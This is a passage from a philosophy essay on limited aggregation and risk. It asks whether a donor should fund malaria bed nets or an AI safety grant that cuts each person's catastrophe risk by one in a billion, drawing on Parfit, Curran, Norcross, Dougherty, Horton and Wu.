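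Francis uses in-flight entertainment to show that people already see the difference. Making the screens and other parts adds to air pollution, which by one estimate killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. The market for these systems is worth between $3 billion and $10 billion a year, or 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, the industry is responsible for between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Francis allows that the true figure could be very different, but finds it extremely plausible that at least one person has died. Watching a film on a plane is a trivial benefit compared with a life, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should remove the screens.

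He then imagines that manufacturing the systems leaks a chemical into the water supply that is sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year. It now seems much more plausible that manufacturers should stop making them.

But the two examples also differ in how the deaths are caused. In the pollution example, the industry adds slightly to a harm with millions of causes, and nobody could trace a particular death to a particular screen, whereas in the chemical example one industry causes all the deaths. A fairer comparison would keep the leak but make the victims unknown, so that the chemical is sure to kill several people a year but nobody can tell who has the allergy. Many people would still want the leak stopped. If so, the reaction to air pollution has more to do with diffuse causes than with anonymous victims, and it gives less support to letting headaches outweigh eight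 random deaths.

A full aggregationist can draw a different conclusion from such examples. The philosopher Alastair Norcross used one to argue that people already accept deaths for the sake of convenience, so they can't really believe that trivial benefits never outweigh a life. Francis thinks the distinction between known and unknown victims answers Norcross. Francis accepts that some readers will still think an agent must prevent statistical deaths rather than any number of trivial harms. He suggests that they reject the rule in step 2, which would also remove the argument for counting the AI claims.

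### No lower limit

The argument also works for any risk smaller than one in a billion, as long as the lottery is large enough. If a lottery will kill 800 people out of 800 trillion, each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying. It seems just as clear as before that the agent should save 800 people rather than Ted, and the remaining steps are the same.

With only 8.3 billion people to protect, this makes little practical difference. A grant that lowered each person's risk by one in a trillion would avert 0.0083 deaths in expectation, far fewer than the nets. It would have to protect more than five trillion people to avert more deaths than the nets. But Curran cites Greaves and MacAskill, who put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more on what they call a very conservative calculation. If those people have claims just as living people do, which she grants for the sake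 of argument, a one-in-a-trillion benefit to each of them is worth 100 expected deaths averted, 20 times as many as the nets. So Francis's view doesn't let limited aggregationists set aside small claims to a better far future.

The donor could add a separate rule to ignore very small probabilities. That rule would apply to the AI grant, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of making any difference, but not to the lottery, which is certain to kill people. It would therefore treat a shared risk differently from the same risk in a lottery. The argument for Small Risks Are Relevant depends on treating them alike.

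### The worst that might happen

The AI claims stay relevant because the catastrophe would kill people. But many estimates of AI risk also cover outcomes in which people lose control of the future without dying early. Suppose such an outcome would be as bad for each person as paraplegia, with a strength of 40. The AI claims would still pass a one-tenth threshold against Donald, which requires a strength of 10. But the AI grant's total would fall from 830 to 332, and the donor should buy nets. The donor should choose the grant only if the catastrophe would be at least 60% as bad for each person as death.

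Measuring a claim's staying power by the worst possible outcome also causes a problem with headaches. Someone who doesn't get a painkiller has a minute chance of driving carelessly because of the pain and dying in a crash. Taken literally, the rule in step 2 of the procedure gives that person's claim a staying power of 100, the same as any other claim against a risk of death. Headaches would then count against Donald's life, and a little over 100,000 of them would outweigh it, which limited aggregation is meant to prevent.

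The natural fix is to split the claim of each person with a headache in two. The headache itself has a staying power of 0.001 and is irrelevant next to Donald's claim. The chance of a fatal crash stays relevant but has very little weight. If that chance is one in a billion, it would take a billion people with headaches to match Donald, and the painkillers would then be expected to prevent one death. This seems reasonable, but Francis's procedure assigns one staying power to each person's claim. Splitting the claim would mean judging relevance by the harms in different outcomes, as some ex post theorists do.

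## Single grants and whole programmes

Nobody expects one $25,000 grant to deal with AI risk. Suppose donors make a million such grants, for $25 billion in total, and the effects simply add up. Each person's risk of death then falls by 1 in 1,000, which averts 8.3 million deaths in expectation. The average net recipient gains only 1 in 1,500.

The potential net recipients are among the 8.3 billion people, so on these figures the whole AI programme would make the average recipient safer than a net would. Small children would still do better with a net, which cuts their risk by about 1 in 400, but a claim to a 1-in-1,000 benefit is large enough to count even beside theirs. Yet a donor who applied a relevance threshold of one thousandth to each grant separately would reject all one million grants.

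Buying more nets doesn't strengthen each person's claim in this way, because each batch protects different people, while every AI grant protects the same people. But the benefits to one person add up over time, since charities have to replace nets. If a family received new nets seven times in twenty years, each member's total risk reduction might be about 1 in 200. A donor who adds up the benefits of many AI grants should also add up the benefits of those nets.

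The table shows how the AI claims grow with the budget if effects are additive. The $276 million is what GiveWell granted for nets in the DRC in 2026.

| Spending on AI safety | Grants of $25,000 | Each person's risk reduction | Compared with an average net recipient's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 670,000 times weaker |
| $16.7 million | 667 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1,000 times weaker |
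| $276 million | 11,040 | 1 in 90,000 | 60 times weaker |
| $2.5 billion | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 times weaker |
| $25 billion | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 times stronger |

With a threshold of one thousandth, a foundation with $17 million to spend should choose AI safety, which would avert about 5,600 deaths in expectation, compared with 3,400 for nets. But if the same money is split among 680 donors with $25,000 each, every donor should buy nets. The projects and the people they protect are the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that merely pooling their money could change what the donors ought to do.

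### When the effects stop adding up

A programme cannot remove more risk than exists. Median expert forecasts for 2050 imply a baseline risk of about 0.1% to 5% per person, depending on the scenario. If each grant removes the same small fraction of the remaining risk, then with a 5% baseline a million grants would cut each person's risk by about 1 in 1,010, only slightly less than adding up their separate effects would give. With a 0.1% baseline, they would cut it by about 1 in 1,580, slightly less than a bed net does.

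Returns may diminish much faster than that if funders pick the best projects first. Suppose funders have already spent $250 million on AI safety, the next $25,000 lowers everyone's risk by one in a billion, and the total reduction grows with the square root of total spending. The next 667 grants would then reduce risk by 98% as much as they would without diminishing returns, so the result barely changes for the donors with the joint bank account. A million more grants, however, would cut each person's risk by only about 1 in 5,500.

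On the same assumptions, nets become the better buy once funders have spent roughly another $440 million on AI safety. By then the extra grants have lowered each person's risk by about 1 in 76,000, a fiftieth of the reduction from a net. A limited aggregationist with a threshold of one tenth would therefore never count the AI claims while the programme was worth expanding, but one with a threshold of one thousandth would count them long before the extra spending reached $440 million.

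Effects could also grow faster than spending, up to a point. A campaign for a new law might achieve nothing until it could afford a full-time staff, so the value of one donor's $25,000 would depend on what other donors gave.

### What many small acts do together

Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act. In his Drops of Water case, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert with agonising thirst, and a thousand altruists each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will share the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If effects that small didn't matter, no altruist would have a reason to contribute, and the men would go without. Parfit concludes that each altruist ought to pour in a pint because of what they will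 do together, provided each believes that enough of the others will do the same.

Parfit makes the same point about harm. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, although no single torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself.

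A limited aggregationist can accept both verdicts, because nothing competes with the wounded men's thirst or the victims' pain. But suppose each altruist could instead give the whole pint to a different thirsty villager, and that a pint would do a wounded man 1.5 times as much good as a villager, because he is thirstier. Each altruist then compares one villager's claim to a pint with a thousand men's claims to a thousandth of a pint each. The villager's claim is 667 times stronger than each man's, so with a threshold of one tenth the altruist should help the villager. If every altruist reasons this way, a thousand villagers get a pint each, and a thousand men with stronger claims to a pint get nothing.

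Parfit calls this an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards and everyone together does worse by them as a result. He doesn't think such dilemmas refute the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests, since that theory only tells each individual what to do. They are more awkward for a moral theory that is supposed to tell a whole community of donors how to treat other people.

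### Small chances as well as small effects

An AI grant offers people a small chance of a great benefit. Parfit treats such chances separately from benefits nobody can notice, and thinks they are even harder to dismiss. A very small chance is still a chance, whereas someone might plausibly say that an unnoticeable benefit isn't a benefit.

In one of his examples, a voter has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a United States presidential election. With 200 million Americans, voting has a positive expected benefit if the better candidate's victory would bring the average American a net benefit more than half as great as the burden of voting on the voter. In the other, a nuclear engineer ignores any chance of a catastrophic fault at or below one in a million. If a reactor has a thousand components and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the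 chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 31%.

Parfit says that tiny chances matter when they affect very many people or when people take them very many times. A limited aggregationist can accept the second reason without the first. In the reactor case, the repeated risks add up to a large risk over the year for anyone living nearby, so each of those people has a strong claim. In the voter case, the reason to vote depends on adding up tiny expected benefits across a whole population, which a limited aggregationist refuses to do when a stronger claim competes.

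The AI grant resembles the engineer's case only if other people make similar grants. Parfit considers a lone torturer who presses the button once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He is inclined to think this is wrong but concedes that many people disagree, because the torturer adds only a tiny amount of pain and his act isn't part of a set that together causes noticeable harm. Similarly, the argument from what donors do together has little force if only one donor funds AI safety.

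A donor also cannot claim an equal share of what all the donors achieve together. Parfit imagines a rescue that needs four people to save a hundred miners. If a fifth person joins, each rescuer's equal share is twenty lives, but the miners would have lived without the fifth person, who could have saved ten other people elsewhere. So even if a million AI grants together cut everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000, a donor who adds one more should credit that grant only with the further reduction it causes.

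The altruists can be sure of relieving the men's thirst, whereas even a million AI grants together have a 99.9% chance of saving nobody if the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. On the ex ante view this hardly matters, because each person's chance of survival has risen by 1 in 1,000, which is worth about 18 days to someone with fifty years left. On the ex post view the whole programme is still very unlikely to save anyone.

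### The volcano and the lotteries

Curran confronts a similar problem in her case Natural Disaster, in which a volcano threatens a city of 10 million. An engineering project that removes the 0.05% risk would avert 5,000 deaths in expectation. But each resident's claim is 2,000 times weaker, both ex ante and ex post, than that of the patient the government could treat instead, so Curran's view appears to favour the patient.

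She uses two lotteries to explain her first answer, which appeals to a whole programme of disaster prevention. In Lottery, an agent can save one life or receive one ticket in a lottery with N tickets. If the agent's ticket wins, 100,000 people who would otherwise die will live. When N is large, the agent can't expect the ticket to save anyone and should save the one life. In Grand Lottery, the agent can save X lives or receive one ticket in each of X such lotteries. With enough lotteries, it is nearly certain that at least one ticket will win, and so that 100,000 people will have strong ex post claims to the tickets.

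If each lottery ticket has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning, matching the odds of the eruption, then 2,000 tickets in separate lotteries give only a 63% chance of at least one win, and a 95% chance takes about 6,000. No government has 6,000 volcano projects to choose from. A real programme would be nearly certain to save lives mainly because it also dealt with floods and earthquakes, which happen much more often, and the justification for the volcano project would depend on that other work.

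The programme also helps only on the ex post view. If each lottery protects a different town, adding another town doesn't improve anyone's own chance of survival. By contrast, each extra grant in an AI programme improves the same people's chances, which strengthens their ex ante claims, but even a million grants raise the chance that anyone benefits to only 0.1%.

The ex post view has its own difficulty, because its verdict can depend on how an agent divides decisions. Steuwer imagines a pollutant in California's water that will cause every resident to lose a little finger. A chemical would neutralise it but has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing each resident, independently of the others. If the state releases the chemical to all 40 million Californians, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die. If Santa Barbara County releases it to its roughly 450,000 residents, the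 chance is just over 1%. An ex post theorist might therefore forbid the state to release the chemical but allow every county to do so, although each resident would face the same risk either way. The ex ante view avoids this result because splitting up the population doesn't change anyone's own chances.

### Why the programme argument might not reach AI

Curran doesn't think a programme of work on catastrophes in the far future can use the same justification. Each project changes the odds so little that no one could fund enough of them to be nearly certain of saving lives.

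For AI risk to people alive now, the number of projects is less of an obstacle, since a large government could spend $25 billion. But if the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, no amount of spending can make a programme nearly certain to save anyone. Even a programme that removed all the risk would have a 95% chance of saving nobody, because the catastrophe probably wasn't going to happen. On this argument, someone who thought catastrophe almost inevitable could justify a sufficiently effective programme in the way Curran justifies flood defences, but someone who put the risk at 5% could not.

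Curran's second answer depends on why a project is unlikely to save lives. Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably work, so the only doubt is whether the disaster will happen, and that doubt shrinks over longer periods. If the chance of an eruption is 0.05% a year, defences that lasted about 1,400 years would have an even chance of being needed. Work on the far future is unlikely to help because of a lack of control, which a longer period doesn't fix.

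AI safety work probably combines dependable safeguards with speculative research that might not help even if the danger is real. But most people alive now will be dead within a century whatever happens, so extending the period can't do much for them. Curran's second answer therefore supports dependable safeguards better than it supports the AI grant.

### Seventy per cent, and passengers

One worry Curran herself raises about the programme argument is that it covers only programmes that are nearly certain to save lives. A disaster programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth considering, but a claim discounted by 30% is weaker than a patient's undiscounted claim, so a contractualist who compares claims one against one would have to prefer the patient.

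Curran replies that the argument at least covers the cases that would be hardest to give up. She also suggests adding up claims of similar strength, as limited aggregationists do. A claim to 70% of a life is surely relevant to a claim to a whole life, so with enough people at risk the government should choose the programme.

On this second reply, the programme only has to be likely enough to save lives that its claims pass the relevance threshold, rather than nearly certain to save them. Against a patient who will certainly die, a 10% chance is enough if the threshold is one tenth, and a 0.1% chance is enough if it is one thousandth. A million AI grants provide exactly a 0.1% chance if their effects add. A limited aggregationist who combined Curran's programme argument with a threshold that low would have to count the AI claims, and 8.3 million expected deaths averted would then outweigh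 the million patients whom the same $25 billion could cure at $25,000 each.

Her other worry is that weak projects could be justified by including them in strong programmes. Suppose a government can justify its disaster programme by the lives it will almost certainly save, and then adds a project that does nothing. The enlarged programme will still almost certainly save lives, so it is still justified, as long as the project doesn't endanger people and its money wouldn't otherwise have met claims as strong and as numerous as those supporting the programme. A useless $25,000 project could be justified this way even if the money would otherwise have bought nets for 7,500 people.

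Judging each project only by what it adds brings back the original problem, because the volcano project on its own adds only a 0.05% chance of saving anyone. A more promising solution is for the government to look at the whole programme when deciding whether people's claims are large enough to count, and at the single project when deciding how much weight to give it. A useless project would then get no weight. The AI grant would get a weight of 8.3 expected deaths averted, against five for nets, provided the rest of the programme was large enough to make the claims relevant.

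This leaves the donor to decide what belongs to the programme. It could be all AI safety work by all donors this year, or everything anyone ever does to keep a given person alive. With the widest definition, no reduction in someone's risk of death would be too small to count, because every reduction would be part of a large programme. Francis reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. With a narrow definition, whether a reduction counts again depends on how the donor happens to divide the spending.

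### Justifying each stage

Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a rule against programme-level justification, the Decomposition Test. As Steuwer explains it, a plan passes only if the agent can justify each action in it to each person affected at the time of that action. A plan that was in everyone's interest at the start can still fail.

Frick uses the test to condemn a plan for medical experiments. The experiments improve everyone's prospects before anyone knows who the subjects will be, but once the researchers have picked them, they have to impose severe hardship on particular people, who can object. Steuwer applies the test to a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, which Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for. Only one airman in four survived his missions. The base rejected a plan to send half of the planes with more bombs and too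 little fuel to return, although it would have doubled each airman's chance of survival before the selection. Frick's test supports that decision, since the commanders would eventually have had to send half the men to certain death.

If the donor applies the Decomposition Test to the AI programme, every grant fails on the standard ex ante view with a threshold of one thousandth. Before each grant, 7,500 people can object that a net would do far more for each of them than the grant would do for anyone. The donor can't answer by citing what the other 999,999 grants will achieve.

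The test may be too strict. It would also rule out most disaster programmes, because on the ex ante view each project is hard to justify to a dying patient. In the examples of the experiments and the airmen, the agent learns or selects who will bear the burden partway through the plan. Nothing like that need happen between the first AI grant and the last. On the simple sum, most potential net recipients would do better if the donors finished the AI programme than if they bought nets. Choosing between one grant and one batch of nets at every stage would leave those people worse off, so it is doubtful that doing so respects their claims.

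It is also unclear what counts as a stage. If a parliament transfers $25 billion to a safety agency in a single vote, the transfer might pass the test as one action. If it pays in a million instalments, each instalment fails. Frick could reply that the instalments are different because the parliament can change its mind after each one. But then a government could improve its moral position by giving up its ability to change its mind.

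### Small risks taken again and again

Many small risks can add up to a death just as many small grants can add up to large protection. Lazar sets out the resulting puzzle as three judgments that seem hard to combine:

1. Saving a life is more important than preventing any number of headaches.
2. In a single choice, an agent should prevent enough headaches rather than remove a sufficiently small risk of death.
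3. People may go on making choices of the second kind even though they know that, in the long run, someone will die.

Ordinary life depends on the third judgment. Lazar points out that people take painkillers for minor headaches and then drive, although the drugs occasionally have side effects that could cause a crash. Towns plant trees beside main roads for their looks, and sooner or later one of the trees will contribute to a fatal accident. If the whole series of such acts counts as one choice between lives and trivial benefits, the first judgment seems to forbid it.

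One response is to judge each act separately and hold that a series is permissible if every act in it is. That would allow the trees and the painkillers, but a donor who used this defence would struggle to justify the AI grant by the combined effect of a million grants. Lazar thinks the response might work but calls it "drawing a long bow", and says philosophers still need a theory of how the permissibility of single acts affects that of a sequence.

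The ex ante view offers another solution, at least when the same people bear the risks and enjoy the benefits. Over a lifetime, someone who lives near the road has a slightly greater chance of dying in a crash but enjoys thousands of pleasanter journeys. If the benefit to each person outweighs the added risk, nobody has a claim against the trees, even when the town considers the whole series. A donor could therefore judge both trees and AI grants by the series and still approve of both.

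Lazar's own answer is his hybrid view, which weighs each person's prospects against the harms others might suffer. Suppose that in each of 9,000 choices one person faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of death unless a large group accepts a 90% chance of a headache. If the groups never accept, the expected number of deaths across the series is 0.9. None of the people at risk of death has a claim, because anyone would have to accept a risk that small to spare enough other people a headache. The people at risk of headaches don't have claims either, because anyone would have to accept a headache to avert 0.9 expected deaths. With no claims on either side, the agent may choose the option with less expected harm overall. If there are enough headaches, that means preventing them, which is also the verdict when the agent takes the choices one at a time.

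In the donor's choice, the hybrid view, full aggregation and Francis's view all favour AI safety for a single grant. They also favour it for a million grants if the grants' effects add up. How the donor divides the spending matters only on views that let a threshold exclude the AI claims.

### A donor and a government

A government can decide on a programme, pay for it and keep it going, so it is natural to ask it to justify the whole programme. Its citizens also face many of its decisions over a lifetime, so someone who loses when it builds flood defences elsewhere may gain when it funds a hospital nearby. But a villager in the DRC who goes without a bed net because a foreign donor prefers AI safety may never benefit from that donor's other choices.

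The competing claims also differ, because national governments spend most of their money at home, where the alternative to an AI programme is more likely to be treating someone who is dying than giving a bed net to someone who would probably survive without it. If a million grants cut every American's risk by 1 in 1,000, the $25 billion would avert about 330,000 American deaths in expectation, at roughly $76,000 each, far less than the $10 million at which Jones values a life. But each citizen's claim would be a thousand times weaker than a dying patient's, though stronger than an average net recipient's. A government that disregards claims less than a tenth as strong as the competing ones would therefore have to treat the patients first, even though it could have chosen the AI programme over nets.

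A donor with $25,000 can only add to a programme, so on Parfit's argument the donor's decision depends on what other people are likely to give. Suppose the donor judges relevance by everyone's combined AI safety spending and uses a threshold of one thousandth. If effects add up and other funders give $10 million, the programme cuts each person's risk by about 400 in a billion, and the claims are too weak to count against a net recipient's. If they give $20 million, the claims count and the donor should join them. If they give billions, the claims are stronger still, but the most useful projects may already be funded, and the next $25,000 might do more good if spent on nets.

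## Arguments that small risks must always be summed

The donor can disregard the AI claims only if a relevance threshold excludes them. Several philosophers think no such threshold can be defended, because people accept small risks of death for trivial benefits all the time, and those risks add up to deaths. If they are right, limited aggregation is false, and the donor should add up all 8.3 billion claims and fund AI safety.

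### Deaths for convenience

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) uses speed limits to argue that most people have no good reason to deny that enough headaches can outweigh a death. A limit of 50 miles per hour across the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be slower journeys, but most people don't think the government has to impose one. Anyone who disagrees can consider a limit of 40 or 30 miles per hour, or a ban on private cars. So most people seem to accept that enough convenience can outweigh some deaths. Norcross even accepts that it could be permissible to kill someone to prevent enough headaches.

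He considers differences that people might point to between the speed-limit and headache cases. Drivers choose to take the risk and benefit from faster roads, but child passengers don't choose it, and exhaust fumes kill people who never go near a car. Higher limits aren't quite certain to cause deaths, but this matters little, because giving the victim of the headache cure a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving wouldn't make the cure much more acceptable.

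Francis replies to this kind of argument that nobody knows who the road victims will be, and Norcross offers two examples against this reply. In one, a governor bombs a city so that nobody can find out who had survived an earlier accident, which is no better than having the survivors identified and shot. In the other, a computer is about to pick at random which of two condemned prisoners to spare, and an official unplugs it, so both die. One more person has died than should have, though there is no fact about which one. These examples show that the deaths of unknown people matter. But Francis denies that an unknown person's claim can stop headaches from counting, and the examples don't show that it can, because in neither would sparing people have meant giving up anything of value.

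A year later, Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, put the argument into two premises:

1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day.

It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Norcross supports the first premise by pointing out that the risks would kill five people on average, with less than a 1% chance that nobody would die. He supports the second by noting that people with headaches drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, which carries a small risk of death.

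A limited aggregationist can accept the conclusion, because it is about which outcome is better, and still deny that an agent should let someone die to prevent headaches. The first premise is also much less obvious if the risks are correlated. If the five million would all die together or not at all, there would be a 99.9999% chance that nobody died, and many people would hesitate to sacrifice someone. The risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone has this structure, so Norcross's argument doesn't directly support counting the AI claims.

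### The same small risk, many times over

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without ranking outcomes, so that people who reject utilitarianism can't dismiss the argument as easily. He argues that two attractive principles are inconsistent. Many-Few forbids an agent to give small benefits to many people rather than save someone else's life. Risk Tolerance allows an agent to expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that person a small benefit. It explains why you may drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway, or serve a guest raw fish.

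His example is a victim who has swallowed poison and will have a headache and then die. An agent can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one is sure to save the victim's life but does nothing for the headache. The chancy one cures the headache as well, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing at all. The argument then runs:

1. The agent may bring the chancy antidote to one victim. (Risk Tolerance implies this.)
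2. If so, the agent may bring it to any sequence of victims, one after another.
3. So the agent may bring it to any sequence of victims.
4. If the sequence is long enough, it is nearly certain that about one victim in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
5. So the agent may make that result nearly certain.
6. The reliable antidote would have saved everyone and left them all with headaches. So the agent may make it nearly certain that 999,999,999 people lose their headaches and one other person dies.
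7. If it is wrong to bring about a distribution of benefits and harms, it is wrong to make that distribution nearly certain.
8. So the agent may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save a life.

The last line contradicts Many-Few. The sequence has to be much longer than a billion people, since with exactly a billion there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. With a hundred billion, the number of deaths will almost certainly be close to a hundred.

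The second step seems the easiest to reject. One reason to reject it is Parfit's point that tiny chances matter when people take them very many times, but Dougherty thinks this point is mistaken when the risks are independent. If you leave the house on Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on, whether you should go back depends on Tuesday's risk, not on how often you failed to go back last month. Likewise, the risk to the millionth poison victim is no larger because 999,999 others took the same antidote. He contrasts this with a small lifeboat whose chance of sinking doubles with each child who boards, where earlier choices do matter because they raise the risk to the next child.

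Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that the argument depends on an ambiguity. The second step could mean that the agent has a separate permission for each victim, or that the agent has permission to treat the whole sequence this way. The first reading is plausible, but the argument works only on the second, and permissions don't always combine. For example, someone who promises not to do two harmless things together may still do either one. But if the whole sequence is wrong and the risks are independent, it is hard to say which dose the agent should have withheld, which is the difficulty behind Lazar's puzzle about repeated risks.

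Dougherty also considers the objection that everyday risks may reflect only our ignorance, because the outcome of a drive to the airport is already determined. He answers that we would still be blameworthy for taking such risks if it would be wrong to take real chances of the same size.

The other escape is the ex ante view, on which the agent may repeat the chancy antidote because it is in each victim's interest. Dougherty rejects this view using a case in which a roulette wheel will deliver antidotes at random to a billion poisoned people. The agent can load the wheel with a billion vials that save lives but leave headaches, or with 999,999,999 vials that save lives without leaving headaches, so that one person gets nothing. If a headache is worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of death, the second option is in everyone's interest in advance. Dougherty finds that option plainly wrong, and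 this is a form of the objection about statistical lives.

People who hold the ex ante view can accept this verdict, as Steuwer does with his own roulette wheel. They can deny the seventh step because a death from a lottery that was in everyone's interest wrongs nobody, whereas abandoning a known person wrongs that person. So Dougherty's argument is most damaging to limited aggregationists who want an unknown victim's death to exclude headaches from consideration but also want to permit driving friends to the airport. It is much weaker against someone who ignores the AI claims because each person's own chances barely change.

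Dougherty doesn't say which principle to reject. He admits that he thinks about a one-in-a-billion risk much as he does about no risk at all, and suspects that other people's reactions are no more reliable. This is a reason to doubt the feeling that a one-in-a-billion gain from the AI grant doesn't matter.

### Horton's corridor

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no partially aggregative view can be adequate and that the only plausible response is full aggregation. His argument uses three cases, which Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates in slightly simplified form. Let N be some enormous number.

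- **One snap:** By snapping your fingers you can cure a stranger's headache, but there is a one-in-N chance that someone else will die.
- **One big snap:** By snapping your fingers you can cure N headaches, but one person, chosen at random from N others, will die.
- **The corridor:** You walk past N pairs of rooms. Each pair has a button that cures the headache of the person on the left and gives the person on the right a ticket in a lottery with N tickets. At the end of the corridor, somebody draws a ticket, and whoever holds it dies.

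Most limited aggregationists would say that you should snap in the first case, since people drive to fetch aspirin for each other, and that you must not snap in the second. Pressing any one button in the corridor seems just like snapping in the first case, so you should press it. But pressing all N buttons has the same result as snapping in the second case, which on their view you must not do.

Horton's argument doesn't require the step from a near certainty to a certainty that Dougherty's does, because exactly one person dies if you press every button. But the people at risk in the corridor get nothing in return, so a defender of limited aggregation can't appeal to their interests.

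Wu identifies three assumptions that connect the cases. The first is that a choice within a series should get the same verdict as an identical choice made alone, if it doesn't affect the other choices. The second is that if each choice in a series is permissible, the whole series is permissible. The third is that if a series is permissible, so is choosing its final result in a single step. Horton's argument has three versions, depending on whether it starts and ends with what you may do or with what you must do, and each version needs its own form of these assumptions.

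An ex ante theorist can escape the corridor by accepting the big snap, since each person on the right faces only a one-in-N risk. Wu then shows that escaping this way isn't enough, because the same assumptions make trouble when nobody faces any risk. Suppose 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. You have to make three choices:

- On Monday, you can save 2 lives or 40 arms, so you save the arms.
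- On Tuesday, you can save 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, so you save the fingers.
- On Wednesday, you can save 3,200 fingers or 1 life, so you save the life.

By Wednesday evening you have saved 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when you could have saved 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers. In a single choice between those two results, you should take the second under any sensible theory.

The donor's options can produce the same pattern. Suppose the threshold is one thousandth, and the flood defences from earlier lower the risk of death by one in a million for each of 6 million people. Suppose also that on each of three days the donor can choose an ordinary grant or a different kind of grant that is a tenth larger than usual.

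| Day | Larger grant | Ordinary grant | What limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Nets for 8,250 people (5.5 deaths averted) | Flood defences for 6 million (6) | Flood defences |
| Tuesday | Flood defences for 6.6 million (6.6) | AI safety, one in a billion each (8.3) | AI safety |
| Wednesday | AI safety, 1.1 in a billion each (9.1) | Nets for 7,500 people (5) | Nets |

The donor funds nets, flood defences and AI safety work that avert 19.3 deaths in expectation, but could have funded a tenth more of each, which would have averted 21.2.

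### Giving up the principles about choice over time

Wu concludes that risk isn't the source of the problem. Limited aggregation conflicts with the three assumptions taken together, and Wu thinks those assumptions are wrong because they also clash with common judgments unrelated to aggregation.

Each version of the assumptions has its own counterexample. Suppose nobody has to give up a billionth of a dollar so that one stranger can gain a dollar. If you may refuse this tiny gift each time, the assumptions imply that you may also refuse to give up one dollar so that a billion strangers can gain a dollar each. But that refusal would be wrong.

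A similar problem arises with morally required sacrifices. Someone who could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain by suffering for one more second ought to do it, however long they have already suffered. Yet surely no one is morally required to spend decades in agony to spare other people an hour of pain each.

In the remaining counterexample, someone wears a device that gives electric shocks. A thousand times, they can accept $10,000 to turn it up by an amount they can barely feel. Taking the money seems sensible each time, but by the end they would be in excruciating pain and would give back the $10 million to be free of it.

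This last case matters most because it tests the version of the assumptions that is hardest to give up. If you must take every step, it is very odd to say that you may not choose where the steps lead. Wu admits that the preferences in the shock case are far more controversial than limited aggregation, so an opponent could reject both and keep this version. Wu replies that nobody has a good explanation of why this version should hold when the others fail. Someone who finds the donor's three-day result absurd may think that its absurdity is a good enough explanation.

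Wu argues that the assumptions mix two ways of thinking about a series of choices. On the Immediate Perspective, an agent looks only at what the present choice will change, including its effects on later options. On the Planning Perspective, the agent works out which final results are available and follows a series of choices that leads to one of the best. The two give the same advice for theories whose preferences never form a cycle, so people have had no reason to notice that they differ, but a limited aggregationist has to choose between them.

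If the donor takes the Immediate Perspective, they should fund the flood defences on Monday, and they end up with the smaller set of grants. Wu thinks this is less strange than it looks. If you will be able to improve David Attenborough's lunch next Sunday, and nothing you do today can affect whether you can, then his lunch gives you no reason to do anything today. Similarly, people the donor can help only on Wednesday give the donor no reason to choose one grant over another on Monday. If the donor takes the Planning Perspective, they should fund nets on Monday, because nets belong to the better set.

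Horton objects to both perspectives. Suppose that on Monday the donor could also buy either whole set at once. On the Immediate Perspective, the donor should then buy the larger set, so it matters whether the same purchases take one day or three. On the Planning Perspective, a donor with a weak heart, who might not live until Tuesday, should choose flood defences if Monday is the last chance to give and nets if it isn't. It is hard to believe that the donor's heart affects which people have the better claim. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other perspective, so a limited aggregationist who adopts one perspective can resist the objection to it.

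That reply shows that limited aggregation is consistent, but it doesn't make either result attractive. Still, the donor making a single $25,000 donation faces no series, so on both perspectives the donor should buy nets if the threshold excludes the AI claims. The choice of perspective matters more to a foundation planning thousands of AI grants, because on the Immediate Perspective it would judge each grant by itself and could never appeal to their combined effect.

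### Using different measures for different cases

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks the mistake is to assume that one way of measuring claims under risk suits every case. He proposes that an agent look at each person's chances when everyone's claims favour the same option at the time of the choice, or when the people with opposing claims ought to waive them. When the agent knows that claims conflict and nobody has a duty to waive theirs, she should look at what will happen to people in the end.

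This seems to let someone keep both of Dougherty's judgments. Each poison victim would prefer the chancy antidote, so there is no conflict, and the agent may keep offering it. But a dying person whose rescue competes with relieving a billion headaches has no duty to give up being rescued, so the agent must save that person. The corridor case is harder to classify. Each person on the right might have a duty to accept one ticket to relieve a stranger's headache, but it doesn't obviously follow that all of them must accept their tickets when one is sure to be drawn.

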